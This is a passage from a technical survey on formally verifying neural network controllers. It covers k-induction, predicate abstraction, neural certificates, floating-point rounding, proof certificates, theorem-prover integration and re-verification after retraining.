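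Aurora, the first controller, controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its 30 inputs are three measurements, such as the change in delay, for each of the last ten decisions. It has one hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons, and its single output determines whether the sender raises, keeps or lowers the rate.

Amir and colleagues proved two liveness properties of Aurora. Unlike a safety property, a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. They used k-induction to search for k consecutive states in which the good event does not occur. If no such sequence exists, the event must happen at least once in every k consecutive states.

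- If network conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually raises its rate. The proof needed k = 2 and took a few seconds.
- If conditions stay poor, Aurora eventually lowers its rate. The proof needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours.

The query for k = 5 contains 240 hidden neurons, compared with 96 for k = 2. The two properties also restrict the inputs differently, so the difference in times cannot be attributed to the extra copies alone. Still, 4.5 hours is a long time for a network with a single small hidden layer.

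Pensieve chooses the resolution of the next segment of a streamed video. Amir and colleagues proved that under poor conditions it lowers the resolution before the download ends. The proof used k = 1 and took about 20 minutes. They assumed that each segment lasts 4 seconds and takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. whiRL 1.0 had already refuted the corresponding property, that Pensieve raises the resolution under good conditions.

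whiRL 2.0 did not need k-induction for DeepRM, which assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs. The analysis let the inputs for current resource use take any value and considered queues of five identical jobs. In a few seconds, whiRL 2.0 proved that the network always rates "start job 2" above "wait" under these conditions. The proof exposed a fault in the controller, because the network does this even when no resources are free.

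#### Searching for a threshold

whiRL 2.0 can also search for what Amir and colleagues call invariants. The user specifies an output property and selects the inputs or outputs to restrict, and the tool finds the threshold by binary search. For example, Aurora should never lower its rate when conditions are excellent, but it sometimes does. The search finds a limit on how much. At each step, Marabou checks whether the output can fall below a proposed limit, and the tool halves the remaining range. A second search looks for congestion levels at which Aurora always lowers its rate. Both finish within seconds.

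The two Aurora results describe a single pass through the network and do not show that the system stays within the stated conditions, so they are closer to contracts than to inductive invariants. They are still useful for understanding a controller. Amir and colleagues trained several versions of Aurora to similar average rewards and found that they behaved differently outside the training data. Some versions responded to the ratio between the highest and lowest recent congestion measurements, and others to the absolute size of the measurements.

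Binary search could also find a real invariant for the vehicle. The condition p + v ≤ c passes consecution exactly when c is at least 9. A search between 0 and 10 would test 5, 7.5 and 8.75, which fail, and then 9.375, which succeeds. In general, though, a looser candidate can fail where a tighter one passes, because loosening enlarges both the region where a step may end and the region where it may start.

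Several traits of the three controllers made the proofs feasible. The networks are small, and their inputs are a modest number of measurements with clear meanings, so people can define "poor conditions", which would be hard for camera images. In Aurora, consecutive states share nine of their ten sets of measurements, and whiRL 2.0 uses this overlap to restrict the copies of the network. Many of the properties switch only once from false to true as the inputs become more restricted, which binary search requires. A pipeline that processes images has few of these advantages.

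### Policy predicate abstraction

Predicate abstraction keeps each query to one step, as IC3 does. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann) applies it to systems in which a ReLU network, called the policy, picks an action from a fixed list. The state variables are bounded integers, and an action may have several possible outcomes.

As in Cimatti and colleagues' version of IC3, the method groups states that agree on a list of predicates, such as p ≤ 10, and treats each group as an abstract state. There is an abstract transition from A to B if, in at least one real state in A, the policy picks an action that can lead into B. Finding such a state, called a witness, takes a solver query with one copy of the network. The tool starts with the abstract states that contain initial states and follows the transitions. If it never reaches an abstract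 state that contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

The abstract states that the tool reaches then form an inductive invariant, namely the condition that a real state belongs to one of them:

- Initiation holds because the search starts with every abstract state that contains an initial state.
- Consecution holds because, if x belongs to a reached abstract state and the policy can lead from x to x', then x is a witness for a transition to the abstract state of x'. The search has therefore reached that one too.
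- Safety holds because no reached abstract state contains an unsafe state.

For example, with the predicates p ≤ 10 and p + v ≤ 10, the vehicle starts in the abstract state where both are true and never leaves it.

With n predicates, there can be up to 2ⁿ abstract states. The search has to list every one that the abstract system reaches, including many that have nothing to do with a violation. IC3 instead works backwards from violations, and with implicit predicate abstraction it never lists the abstract states.

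#### When the policy causes the false alarm

If the search reaches an unsafe abstract state, the path may be a false alarm, because the real states along it need not connect. In ordinary predicate abstraction, this happens only when the real system cannot make the required moves. With a policy, it can also happen when the moves are possible but the network would not select them.

A simplified vehicle shows the difference. As before, it starts between 0 and 4 and must not pass 10. It moves in whole metres, and a network picks "fast" (7 metres), "slow" (1 metre) or "stop". The network picks "fast" at positions 0 to 2, "slow" at 3 to 8 and "stop" at 9. It also mistakenly picks "fast" at 10, but the vehicle never gets there.

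Suppose the only predicate is p ≤ 10. The search finds a path from "p ≤ 10" to "p > 10" with one fast move, with position 10 as its witness. The tool first ignores the network and checks whether the vehicle could make this move from an initial state. It could, because a fast move from 4 leads to 11. The tool then runs the network at position 4. The network outputs "slow", so the path is a false alarm caused by the policy.

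Vinzent and colleagues remove such paths by witness splitting, which adds predicates that separate the real state from the witness. Here the new predicate is p < 10, which is true at 4 and false at 10. When p < 10, fast moves end between 7 and 9 and slow moves between 4 and 9, so the vehicle never leaves this abstract state. This makes p < 10 an invariant and completes the proof.

They also tried separating the real state from all other states. For the simplified vehicle, this would isolate position 4 but leave positions 5 to 10 together. The vehicle can reach position 5, and position 10 would still be a witness for an unsafe move, so the proof would need more rounds.

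If the move is impossible even without the network, the tool calculates what would have to be true one step earlier. Our original vehicle illustrates the calculation, although the tool does not apply to that vehicle because its network outputs a speed instead of picking an action. The next position is p + v, so replacing p with p + v in p ≤ 10 gives p + v ≤ 10, which is the predicate the proof needs.

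To check a possible false alarm, the solver looks for a path without the network, and the tool then runs the network on each state of that path. The solver therefore never has to process several copies of the network. This check can miss a real violation that follows the same moves from another initial state. But each refinement separates at least two real states that were previously grouped together, and there are only finitely many states. Vinzent and colleagues therefore prove that the method always finishes with a correct answer, given enough time and memory.

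#### The comparison with nuXmv

The 2023 experiments used 27 policies for planning problems, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. In the blocks problems, a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table. In the sliding puzzle, it is unsafe if tiles are in forbidden positions. In the transport problem, a truck must cross a bridge with limited capacity. Only some policies took the cost of moves into account. The table gives the running times in seconds with witness splitting. A dash means the tool exceeded the limits of 12 hours and 4 GB.

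| Problem | 2×16 | 2×32 | 2×64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, ignoring cost | 8.6 | 13.4 | 81.9 |
| 6 blocks, ignoring cost | 255 | 281 | 5,934 |
| 8 blocks, ignoring cost | 29,156 | – | – |
| Puzzle, ignoring cost | 281 (unsafe) | 39,868 | 42,286 |
| 4 blocks, with cost | 370 | 604 | 25,082 |
| 6 blocks, with cost | 2,413 | 1,324 | – |
| 8 blocks, with cost | 169 (unsafe) | – | – |
| Puzzle, with cost | 8,039 (unsafe) | – | – |
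| Transport | 1.3 (unsafe) | 63.7 (unsafe) | 1.4 (unsafe) |

The tool proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. The largest proof used 128 predicates and took almost the full 12 hours. Most of its 66 refinements dealt with impossible moves, and only 12 with the policy's decisions. The tool first explores the abstract states that agree with the unsafe condition on the most predicates. Without this heuristic, it solved 13 problems instead of 20.

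Vinzent and colleagues encoded the same policies for nuXmv and ran six of its engines: two kinds of bounded model checking, implicit predicate abstraction with k-induction, explicit predicate abstraction, a method that considers only some of the variables at first, and IC3. All except plain bounded model checking can prove safety in principle, but none proved any policy safe. IC3 and explicit predicate abstraction did not finish on any problem, safe or unsafe.

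nuXmv did better at finding violations. Between them, its engines found all six, and for three of these at least one engine was faster than the new tool. In one case, bounded model checking needed 16.5 seconds instead of 281. These violations were at most four steps long, so the queries needed few copies of the network.

IC3's failure here is the most direct evidence about running it on neural policies, but it was run with a general-purpose solver. nuXmv received each network as ordinary constraints, while the new tool used Marabou for many of its queries. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the solver from that of the algorithm. The paper cites the 2012 version of IC3 for software, not its later combination with implicit predicate abstraction. Testing IC3 with a network verifier on the same 27 policies would be much more informative.

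Better predicates might also help. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues look for the variables that affect the policy's decision at the witness. They move some variables part of the way towards their values in the real state and use a solver to check whether the decision can change. If it can't, witness splitting leaves those variables out. This sometimes made the proofs faster, but none of the variants was best overall. The same question arises in IC3 when choosing which bounds of a cube to drop.

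#### Bounding the probability of failure

Some systems can't avoid failure altogether. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to actions whose outcomes have known probabilities. The tool computes bounds on the highest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. It assumes the worst initial state and the worst choice wherever the model allows several transitions without giving their probabilities.

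The abstraction gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, because it includes all the real behaviour. Real paths to unsafe states give a lower bound. To show that the probability exceeds 0.5, for example, the tool may have to collect many paths whose probabilities add up to more than 0.5. Adding the probabilities can cause a new kind of false alarm. Suppose two paths each have probability 0.3, but one starts only at position 0 and the other only at position 4. Their sum is 0.6, but no single starting position allows both paths, so the tool must separate the two positions.

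On 16 of 32 test problems, the tool narrowed the bounds on the probability of failure to within 0.05 of each other. For one policy with two layers of 64 neurons, it took about two hours to establish that this probability was between 0.17 and 0.19. For 10 of the 16 policies, the probability was at least 0.95. On 5 of the other problems, the bounds were less than 0.3 apart when the tool reached its limits, and on the remaining 11 the upper bound was still 1. Some runs had to collect more than 10,000 paths. Five general probabilistic model checkers, in various configurations, together solved only one of the 32 problems.

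### Training a function to be the invariant

K-induction and predicate abstraction build a proof from the property and the system. One can also use machine learning to guess an invariant and then check the guess. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, calls the guessed function a certificate. A proof rule sets conditions on the certificate, and any function that meets them proves the property.

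A common certificate for safety is a barrier function, which assigns a number B(x) to each state x. In discrete time, it can have these conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
2. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x') ≤ 0 for every successor x' of x.
3. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.

The states with B(x) ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant. For the vehicle, B = p + v − 10 meets all three conditions. B can also be a neural network, which can describe curved regions that would take many half-planes or boxes to cover. Checking the second condition involves one copy of the controller and two copies of B, for the current state and the next one.

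The search for B is a loop between a learner and a verifier, known as counterexample-guided synthesis:

```
examples = some sample states, or none
repeat:
    B = a function that fits the examples               # learner
    search for a state that breaks a condition          # verifier
    if there is none: return SAFE, B
    add that state, and its successor if needed, to examples
```

As in IC3, the verifier's answer can be a CTI, but the learner uses it differently. Suppose the learner first proposes p ≤ 10. The verifier returns the step from p = 10, v = 1 to p = 11, v = 0. The second state is unsafe, so B must exclude the first. The learner might next propose p + v ≤ 8, which fits this example and the initial states. The verifier now returns the step from p = 6.5, v = 1.25 to p = 7.75, v = 0.625. This example requires only that B include the second state if it includes the first. The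 learner can include both or exclude the first, and the example doesn't determine which is right.

The vehicle can reach the first state, so excluding it would be a mistake. The mistake may only show up after further counterexamples have traced the state's predecessors back to an initial state. IC3 does this tracing before it adds a lemma. However, the learner can change its whole function after every counterexample, so an early mistake need not be permanent.

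The methods also differ in what they have proved if they run out of time. IC3's frames prove that no violation occurs within a certain number of steps. A trained function that fails its last check proves nothing, even if it is correct for almost every state. If a finite system is unsafe, IC3 eventually finds a path to a violation. The training loop may only fail to fit a function, which can also happen on a safe system if the function is too simple.

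#### Neural invariants for hardware

In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (NeurIPS 2025), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues presented such a loop for verifying reactive systems, which respond continually to inputs. The neural network serves only as the certificate, and the test systems were hardware designs that contained no neural networks.

For a safety property, the certificate assigns a whole number to each state, and the invariant is the set of states whose number is at most a learned threshold. For liveness, the number must also fall whenever the system passes through certain marked states. Since it can't fall forever, the system can pass through them only finitely often. The same network can be used to prove both kinds of property.

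The learner uses mixed-integer programming instead of gradient descent, so it either satisfies all the examples exactly or reports that it can't. It starts with a linear function and no examples. If no linear function fits, it adds a hidden neuron, and it can enlarge the network up to five times. An SMT solver then checks the certificate over the entire state space.

The tests compared it with three established model checkers, including the IC3-based rIC3, on 634 tasks with a limit of five hours each. The table shows how many tasks each tool completed.

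| Property | Tasks | Neural certificate | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Both | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 |

The neural certificates did best on liveness and on combined properties. On pure safety, where an inductive invariant is enough, the established tools solved more tasks, though all 16 of the safety tasks that the new method failed came from a single design. About 80% of the safety tasks were easy enough that both the new method and the fastest established tool finished within a second. The results therefore give little reason to replace IC3 with a trained invariant for ordinary hardware. But the extra neurons clearly helped, since linear functions alone completed 48% of all tasks and the full method completed 87%.

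Using this method on a neural pipeline would take more work. The hardware has finitely many states and the learned weights are integers, so an SMT solver can reason exactly about individual bits. A pipeline with thousands of real-valued neurons would need a network verifier for the check, and the verifier might return "unknown". The learner can't use that result as an example because it doesn't identify a state where the certificate fails.

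#### Invariants for a controller that cannot be changed

Some methods train the controller and the certificate together. Abate describes this for several kinds of property, including safety. If a proof fails, the learner can change the controller as well as the certificate. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* considers a case where this is not possible, because the manufacturer submits a finished controller to a regulator.

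That study looks for a forward-invariant box by keeping the box fixed and changing the coordinates. An invertible neural network, whose input can be recovered from its output, maps the original state to new coordinates. Training adjusts this network until the box appears to be invariant in the new coordinates, and α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that it is. Mapping the box back gives a region in the original coordinates that may be curved. We made the same kind of change for the vehicle when we replaced p and v with p and p + v, but we chose that linear map by hand.

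The method found a proven invariant set for all 45 test systems. A baseline found none and was slower on 40 of them. But the baseline was adapted from a method that normally adjusts the controller too, so the comparison is not strong.

A forward-invariant set proves safety only if it also contains the initial states and no unsafe ones. The sets in the study were centred roughly where experts wanted them, which makes both conditions more likely to hold but does not guarantee them. An invariant from IC3 always contains the initial states.

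## What a finished proof covers

When IC3 or another method finds an invariant for a pipeline and every check passes, the result is a theorem about a transition relation in which each stage computes with real numbers. The deployed pipeline rounds its numbers, runs in a physical world that the relation only approximates, and gets new weights whenever engineers retrain a stage. The programs that checked the theorem may also contain errors.

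### Rounding

Most networks run on floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order of additions can affect the result. In double precision, evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can invalidate a verified property. They trained two image classifiers and, for each, chose 32 images whose labels the verifier MIPVerify had proved would not change under small pixel changes. They adjusted each image's brightness until the proof only just succeeded, then searched the region it covered for an image that the real software misclassified. They repeated the search with five implementations of the same network operation and found such an image in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast algorithm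 with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

These images were extreme because the proofs had almost no margin. IC3 tends to produce such proofs too, because generalisation enlarges a cube until the verifier can no longer block it.

Rounding can also make a stopped vehicle creep forward, as softplus did. In a larger network, a zero output might be the sum of many terms that should cancel, and rounding could leave a speed of 0.0000001 instead. At 50 steps per second, the vehicle would move from 9 to 10 in just over two days.

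We can model the error by letting the computed speed differ from the exact one by up to r, where r < 1. If ordinary software then sets every speed below a threshold slightly larger than r to zero, p + v ≤ 10 is inductive again. The new sum is at most 9 + r, which is less than 10, when q ≤ 9, and the speed is zero when q > 9.

The bound r itself needs a proof for the software that will run. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly stronger property doesn't guarantee that the margin covers the rounding error. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested eight verifiers on networks built to behave differently depending on the precision or order of the calculation. Every verifier wrongly approved some of them. An ordinary network is unlikely to behave like this by accident, but a regulator can't rule it out in a network from an untrusted supplier.

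The order of additions can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX, the standard file format for networks, does not record this order. According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation can cover the deployed network if the network always calculates in the same order and the verifier exactly matches its order, precision and rounding.

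#### Fixed-point arithmetic

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the ordering problem by storing every number as a whole multiple of 2⁻ᶠ, where F is the number of bits after the binary point. Adding these numbers gives the same result in any order as long as no sum overflows. A controller and a model that both use fixed-point arithmetic also have finitely many states, so the original IC3 for circuits applies in principle. But bit-level multiplication is hard for SAT solvers, as CIll's failure with 32-bit multiplication showed.

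*Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) describes choosing a number format as balancing range, precision and the risk of overflow. Overflow can invalidate a correct invariant. Suppose the vehicle's chip stores only non-negative numbers up to 15.75, in steps of 0.25, and wraps around when a result is out of range. At q = 9.5, the subtraction 9 − q gives 15.5 instead of −0.5. The ReLU leaves this unchanged, and the pipeline sets a speed of 7.75. The invariant p + v ≤ 10 is therefore no longer inductive. The tighter invariant p + v ≤ 9 still works because it keeps the subtraction from going below zero.

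A verifier can find such faults by analysing the implementation bit by bit. Sena, Alves and colleagues (2020) did this in *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* for networks written in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for graphics processors. They found violations in about 86% of 21 test cases on a small image-recognition task, with a median running time of around 46 hours. Their tool replaces the CUDA libraries with simplified models, so the results also depend on how accurate those models are. At this speed, bit-precise checking might suit the final invariant of a small controller, but it is too slow for the thousands of queries in an IC3 search.

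### Certificates for the network checks

A separate program can check IC3's invariant by testing initiation, consecution and safety again, so accepting the invariant doesn't require trusting IC3. If an error in IC3's handling of frames or lemmas made the invariant invalid, at least one of these checks would fail. But the consecution check includes the network, so the result still depends on a network verifier, which is a complex program optimised for speed.

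You can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but this can't confirm a report that no counterexample exists. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) therefore has the verifier write a certificate, which is a tree of cases. Each branching point splits a case in two, for example by fixing a ReLU as active in one and inactive in the other. Each leaf contains linear inequalities that have no common solution. The Farkas lemma guarantees that some non-negative multiples of these inequalities add up to an obvious contradiction, so the leaf stores the multipliers as proof.

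For the vehicle, a counterexample to consecution would need q ≤ 10 and a new sum above 10. The certificate has one split:

- If the ReLU is active, then q ≤ 9 and the new sum is 4.5 + q/2. Multiplying q ≤ 9 by 1/2 gives q/2 ≤ 4.5, so the new sum is at most 9, which contradicts a sum above 10.
- If the ReLU is inactive, the new sum is q. Adding q ≤ 10 to q > 10 gives 10 > 10.

A checker for such certificates needs only basic arithmetic and tree traversal, but the tree can be very large. A method that always produced short certificates would prove that NP = coNP, which is unproven and may well be false. Rounding errors in the verifier can also make the proof at a leaf invalid. The checker then rejects that leaf and warns the user, and an SMT solver may be able to supply a correct proof for it.

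The original proof checker for the verifier Marabou was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the mathematics behind it, including the use of the Farkas lemma. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the new checker is slower because it uses exact arithmetic. In their comparison of tools, Marabou produces certificates but α,β-CROWN does not.

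Certificates suit IC3 well because only the final invariant needs them. The search can use the fastest verifier available, even if it occasionally makes errors, and a slower verifier can then certify consecution once. But these certificates describe the network over real numbers, so they do not cover floating-point rounding errors.

### Joining network lemmas to system proofs

Modeling the environment may require mathematics, such as differential equations, that neither network verifiers nor SMT solvers handle well. Researchers often handle this part with an interactive theorem prover, in which a person guides the proof and the program checks every step. The network lemma and the system proof then come from different tools.

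In the work behind *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, a written argument joined the two results, and no program checked the connection. A mistake there can be simple. Suppose engineers trained the vehicle's estimator on positions divided by 10. A contract for positions from 0 to 10 then concerns network inputs from 0 to 1. If someone instead verifies the inputs that correspond to positions from 0 to 1, the proof omits most of the road. Cordeiro and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap, and divide the whole proof into three lemmas:

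1. The network has a certain property.
2. Any network with this property, together with the conversion of its inputs and outputs, meets the contract in physical units.
3. Any component that meets the contract makes the system safe.

#### Vehicle

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) introduced a language in which users write the network's specification once. The compiler translates the specification into queries for Marabou and into code for the theorem prover Agda, so the two tools work from the same statement.

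The network stays outside the prover, in its ONNX file. In Agda, it appears as a function with unknown contents and one known property. Vehicle stores Marabou's result, so rechecking the system proof does not repeat the network proof. It also stores a hash of the network file, which shows whether the file has changed since verification. *CheckINN* (Desmartin, Passmore and colleagues, 2022) instead models the network inside a prover, Imandra, but its proofs did not match the performance of specialised verifiers.

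Daggitt and colleagues tested Vehicle on a car in a crosswind. The car must stay within 3 units of the middle of the road. In each step the wind changes by at most 1, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. A network with over 20,000 nodes reads the current sensor value x and the previous value y, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. Its contract is:

If |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2x − y| < 1.25.

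The proof works by induction and relies on the contract's bound of 1.25 on the network's error. Let S be the sum of the car's position, its velocity and the wind speed, and assume |S| ≤ 2. The next position is S plus the change in wind speed, so it is at most 3 units from the middle. After we substitute the contract into the next value of S, only the network's error and the two sensor errors remain, with the current sensor error counted twice. The new |S| is therefore below 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2, and the induction continues. Daggitt and colleagues admit that the network is far larger than this task needs.

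#### A drug-dosing device

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extends Vehicle to the provers Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proves the car safe in all four supported provers. It then uses Rocq for a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. A ReLU network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons chooses the next dose from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

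The concentration from one dose D after time t is

D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where kₐ and kₑ describe how fast the body absorbs and removes the drug, and V is the blood volume. This concentration peaks at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ). The network's contract requires the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose to stay within the safe limit.

The safety proof is an induction over the doses and assumes they are far enough apart for each to peak before the next. When the patient gets a new dose, the concentration from earlier doses is therefore already falling. The total can never exceed its value at that moment plus the new peak, and the contract keeps this sum within the limit. The Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines. The peak involves irrational numbers, which Vehicle cannot pass to Marabou, so the specification uses numerical bounds that Rocq proves correct. Marabou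 then verified the network.

The result rules out overdosing for treatment of any length. It does not rule out underdosing, because a network that always chose a dose of zero would also satisfy the contract. The Rocq proof holds for any positive, unequal kₐ and kₑ, but Marabou checks the network only for specific values, so a patient with other values may need a new check.

The network lemma is an axiom in Rocq and Imandra, and in Isabelle/HOL it is an assumption of the theory that contains the system proof. The provers do not check the lemma themselves, so users must trust Marabou and the Vehicle compiler. Daggitt and colleagues expect that importing proof certificates could eventually remove the need to trust the verifier.

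### When the assumptions fail

Even a fully certified proof depends on its transition relation and contracts. The vehicle's proof assumes that the estimator never overestimates by more than 1. If it overestimates by 1.5, as in the earlier example, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to this vehicle, which can pass the wall.

A proof's assumptions about the environment can also fail. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that real controllers do not run at a perfectly fixed frequency. Suppose some of the vehicle's steps last up to 10% too long, while stage 1 still predicts the next position as p + v. From p = 9 and v = 1, the vehicle can reach 10.1, so p + v ≤ 10 is no longer inductive. The condition p + 1.1v ≤ 10 is inductive for every step length between 0.9 and 1.1. Adding the uncertainty to the model before the search takes little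 extra work here and removes the assumption of a fixed step length.

Other assumptions need a monitor, which is a small program that checks them while the system runs. To check the estimator's contract directly, the monitor would need to know q, but the estimator exists because q is not known exactly. Suppose a second sensor measures q as m, with an error of at most 0.2. The monitor can accept an estimate d only if

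d ≤ ReLU(9.8 − m)

Since q is at most m + 0.2, every accepted estimate satisfies d ≤ ReLU(10 − q), which is the contract for e = 1. Overestimates of up to 0.6 always pass. Overestimates between 0.6 and 1 are harmless but may be rejected, because the monitor has to allow for the second sensor's error.

After a rejection, the vehicle can replace the estimate with zero and stop. The new sum is q, which is at most 10, so the invariant still holds. With this monitor, a bad estimator can only make the vehicle stop too early, not make it unsafe. The safety proof now depends on the second sensor instead of the estimator.

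The monitor has to act before stage 2 uses the estimate, because once p + v exceeds 10, no later output of the pipeline can prevent a collision. A monitor that compares the vehicle's predicted and actual positions after each move could detect the problem too late. For an aircraft or a patient, stopping may not be safe, and the fallback then needs its own proof.

### After retraining

The system proof in Vehicle covers every network that meets the specification, not just the one in use. After retraining, the hash prevents anyone from reusing the old network's result by mistake. The table shows what retraining and other changes require in a pipeline with one contract per stage.

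| Change | Checks to repeat | Checks that survive |
|---|---|---|
| New weights in one stage, same contract | That stage | All others |
| Looser guarantee for one stage | That stage, and the short formulas that use its guarantee | Other networks, if their input assumptions still hold |
| New environment, same invariant | The environment condition | All networks |
| New chip, library or number format | Rounding bounds for the affected stages | The proof over real numbers |

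The old proof can also reduce the computation needed to check the new network. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang and Shao (2023) compute a guaranteed limit on how far a network's outputs can differ from those of a smaller version, then use the smaller one to analyse the closed loop. The same idea could help with retraining, since the old and new networks may differ little.

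Suppose the old estimator satisfied its contract with e = 0.6, and a verifier proves that the new one differs from it by at most 0.3. The new estimate is then at most ReLU(9.6 − q) + 0.3. This bound meets the contract for e = 1 at every q up to 9.7. Above 9.7, the contract allows only estimates below 0.3, so the verifier still has to check the new network for q between 9.7 and 10.

If the bridge is made of cells, bound propagation can compute bounds on the new network's outputs for each old cell. If a cell's new bounds lie within its old ones, its environment check remains valid. Only the other cells need a new SMT query, and perhaps further splitting. If a cell still fails, IC3 can restart with the old lemmas as candidates and keep those that are still inductive together.
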